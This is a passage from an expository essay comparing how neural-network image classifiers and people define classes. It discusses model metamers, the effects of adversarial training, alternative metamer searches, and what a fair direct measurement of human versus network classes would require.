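Salvatore and colleagues infer volume from dimension, which works only if the sets are about equally wide. A cube with sides half as long as those of the full cube of images also has 3,072 dimensions, but fills only about one part in 10⁹²⁵ of the full cube. The regions where a CIFAR-10 network assigns 90% confidence to each of the ten classes can't overlap, so they can't all fill most of the space, even though each may have about 3,060 dimensions.

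Distance would be a better guide to volume. If half of all static images were at least 24 away from a robust network's class, then by the inequality behind the cube theorem, the class would fill less than one part in 10⁷⁸⁰ of the cube. The measured distances can't prove that the class is this small, because the search may have missed closer images.

Another difference is that people can say an image of static shows nothing, while these networks have to divide their confidence among the labels they were given, though they don't have to give "cat" 90%. Adding a "none of these" label and training on static would probably shrink the measured classes a great deal without teaching the network anything about cats. Networks clearly accept many images that people reject, but showing that they accept exponentially more would require a comparable measurement of people.

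### Images that a network treats as equal

In a second line of research, people look at the images directly. Two stimuli are metamers for an observer if they differ physically but produce the same response, as when different mixtures of light look like the same colour to a person. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues made metamers for networks and tested whether people could recognise them.

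They began with 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bear, bicycle and chair. For each photograph they recorded the activations at one stage of a network. They then started from noise and adjusted it over 24,000 steps until it produced nearly the same activations. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's far better than those of random pairs of images matched each other, and the network gave the metamer and the photograph the same label. Because these networks pass information forward from stage to stage, matching one stage also matches every later one.

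People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise, and then chose one of 16 icons. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people chose correctly for about 89% of photographs, compared with 6% for guessing. For all ten networks with standard training, people's accuracy fell as the matched stage got later, and it was close to chance at the last stages. Many of these metamers looked like noise, although the network classified them as accurately as the photographs.

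Metamers from a network's early stages stayed recognisable to people, mostly because they closely resembled the originals. The test can therefore show roughly where in the network the mismatch with human perception arises.

Self-supervised training, which uses no category labels, gave similar results, as did training that makes networks rely less on texture. The same happened in hearing, where late-stage metamers of spoken words sounded like noise and people rarely picked the right word from 793 options.

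These results don't involve a distance between images, so the concentration theorems don't apply to them. If a classifier agreed with people on every image, any metamer that kept the classifier's label would also keep the human label, and the classifier would pass the test. Failure is therefore not inevitable, which makes metamers stronger evidence than ordinary adversarial examples that human and machine concepts diverge. The digits that people relabelled but networks did not are the same kind of evidence, found within lp balls.

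### What adversarial training changes

To resist adversarial examples, a network must give the original's label to every image that people can't tell from the original, whereas to pass the metamer test, it must not treat an image as equal to the original if people would put that image in another class. Training that improves a network on the first requirement doesn't necessarily improve it on the second.

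Feather and colleagues found that every version of adversarial training they tried made late-stage metamers more recognisable to people, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not. But people still recognised these metamers less well than photographs, and making them choose from 16 icons probably overstated how recognisable the metamers were.

More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 visual networks, robustness and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, mostly because of the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, but people recognised one version's metamers much better than the other's. These results are a reason for caution about the trend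 that Salvatore and colleagues found, because a network's score under attack doesn't determine how well its class matches the human one.

Other networks, like people, mostly failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of standard networks. The better other networks did on a set of metamers, the better people did. So although standard networks agree on photographs of cats, the other images that each one accepts as cats are largely specific to that network. Adversarial examples, by contrast, often fool a second network.

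People might also have private invariances of this kind. Feather and colleagues note that nobody can currently sample human metamers to find out. Their main argument against the possibility is that some changes to training and design greatly reduce the networks' private invariances, so a recognition system doesn't have to have so many. That is a good argument against inevitability, but it leaves open how many private invariances people have.

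### Other searches find other images

Like the samples of Salvatore and colleagues, the metamers began as noise and may not be typical of what the network accepts. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their search may not sample a network's metamers evenly. Adding a preference for smooth images to the search made the metamers easier to recognise, but adversarial training helped more.

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a gradient-free search. At the late layers of standard networks, it found images that other networks, used as observers, recognised far more often than they recognised metamers of the same layers. Those images were also further from the original photographs than the metamers were, so distance is a poor guide to recognition here too.

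*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) generated metamers for several networks at once, switching between the networks every few steps. Late-stage metamers of single networks were again unrecognisable, but those matched to several networks could look natural. This fits the finding that most of the mismatch is specific to each network, because an image that matches several networks can't depend on the quirks of one.

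*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) reports that optimising an image against networks built to recognise images rather than generate them can produce diverse pictures across many concepts and styles. The images a network classifies as cats can thus include both good pictures of cats and noise. The searches show that both kinds exist but don't measure their proportions.

### What a direct measurement would require

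To compare the two classes fairly, researchers would have to use the same sampling rule for the images that people accept as for those that a network accepts. They cannot compute gradients for people, who give only answers. Veerabadran and colleagues found that even a pattern designed to sway people, at two brightness steps, moved their choices only from 50% to 52%. Detecting a shift of that size takes about 2,500 answers, so testing each of 3,072 pixel values separately would take more than seven million answers for a single step of the search. Changing one value by two brightness steps would presumably have a much smaller effect than that pattern.

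*MAME* (2025) takes a more practical approach, using feedback from human viewers to guide the search for metamers while it runs. Such a search can explore a limited number of directions that a model proposes, and it may miss human invariances that the model lacks, as happened when networks designed the attacks on people.

A random walk would avoid this dependence. It would start with a photograph of a cat, make a small random change, and keep the new image if people still call it a cat. Otherwise it would return to the previous image and try again. If small steps can link all the images that people call a cat, a long enough walk visits them evenly. The same procedure works for a network. The researchers would have to let both people and the network decline to answer, and decide what share of people must agree for their answer to count as 90% confidence.

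Showing that the human class has about 3,000 dimensions would take around nine million answers for one class of very small pictures, even if each step needs only one person's answer. A sample of 1,000 images can't vary in more than 999 directions, so the sample would need more than 3,000 images. In a space of 3,072 values, a random walk probably needs thousands of answers to produce each image that is roughly independent of the last one.

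An even sample might also be the wrong one because, as with Dai and Gifford's theorem, most of the images that people would label are presumably close to static with a faint shape in it, and these would dominate the estimate. Giving more weight to clear pictures would bring the sample closer to what people usually mean by a cat, but someone would have to choose the weights. Even with people's labels as the standard, how far a network's class overlaps with theirs would still be a matter of fact, so the comparison would not be circular.
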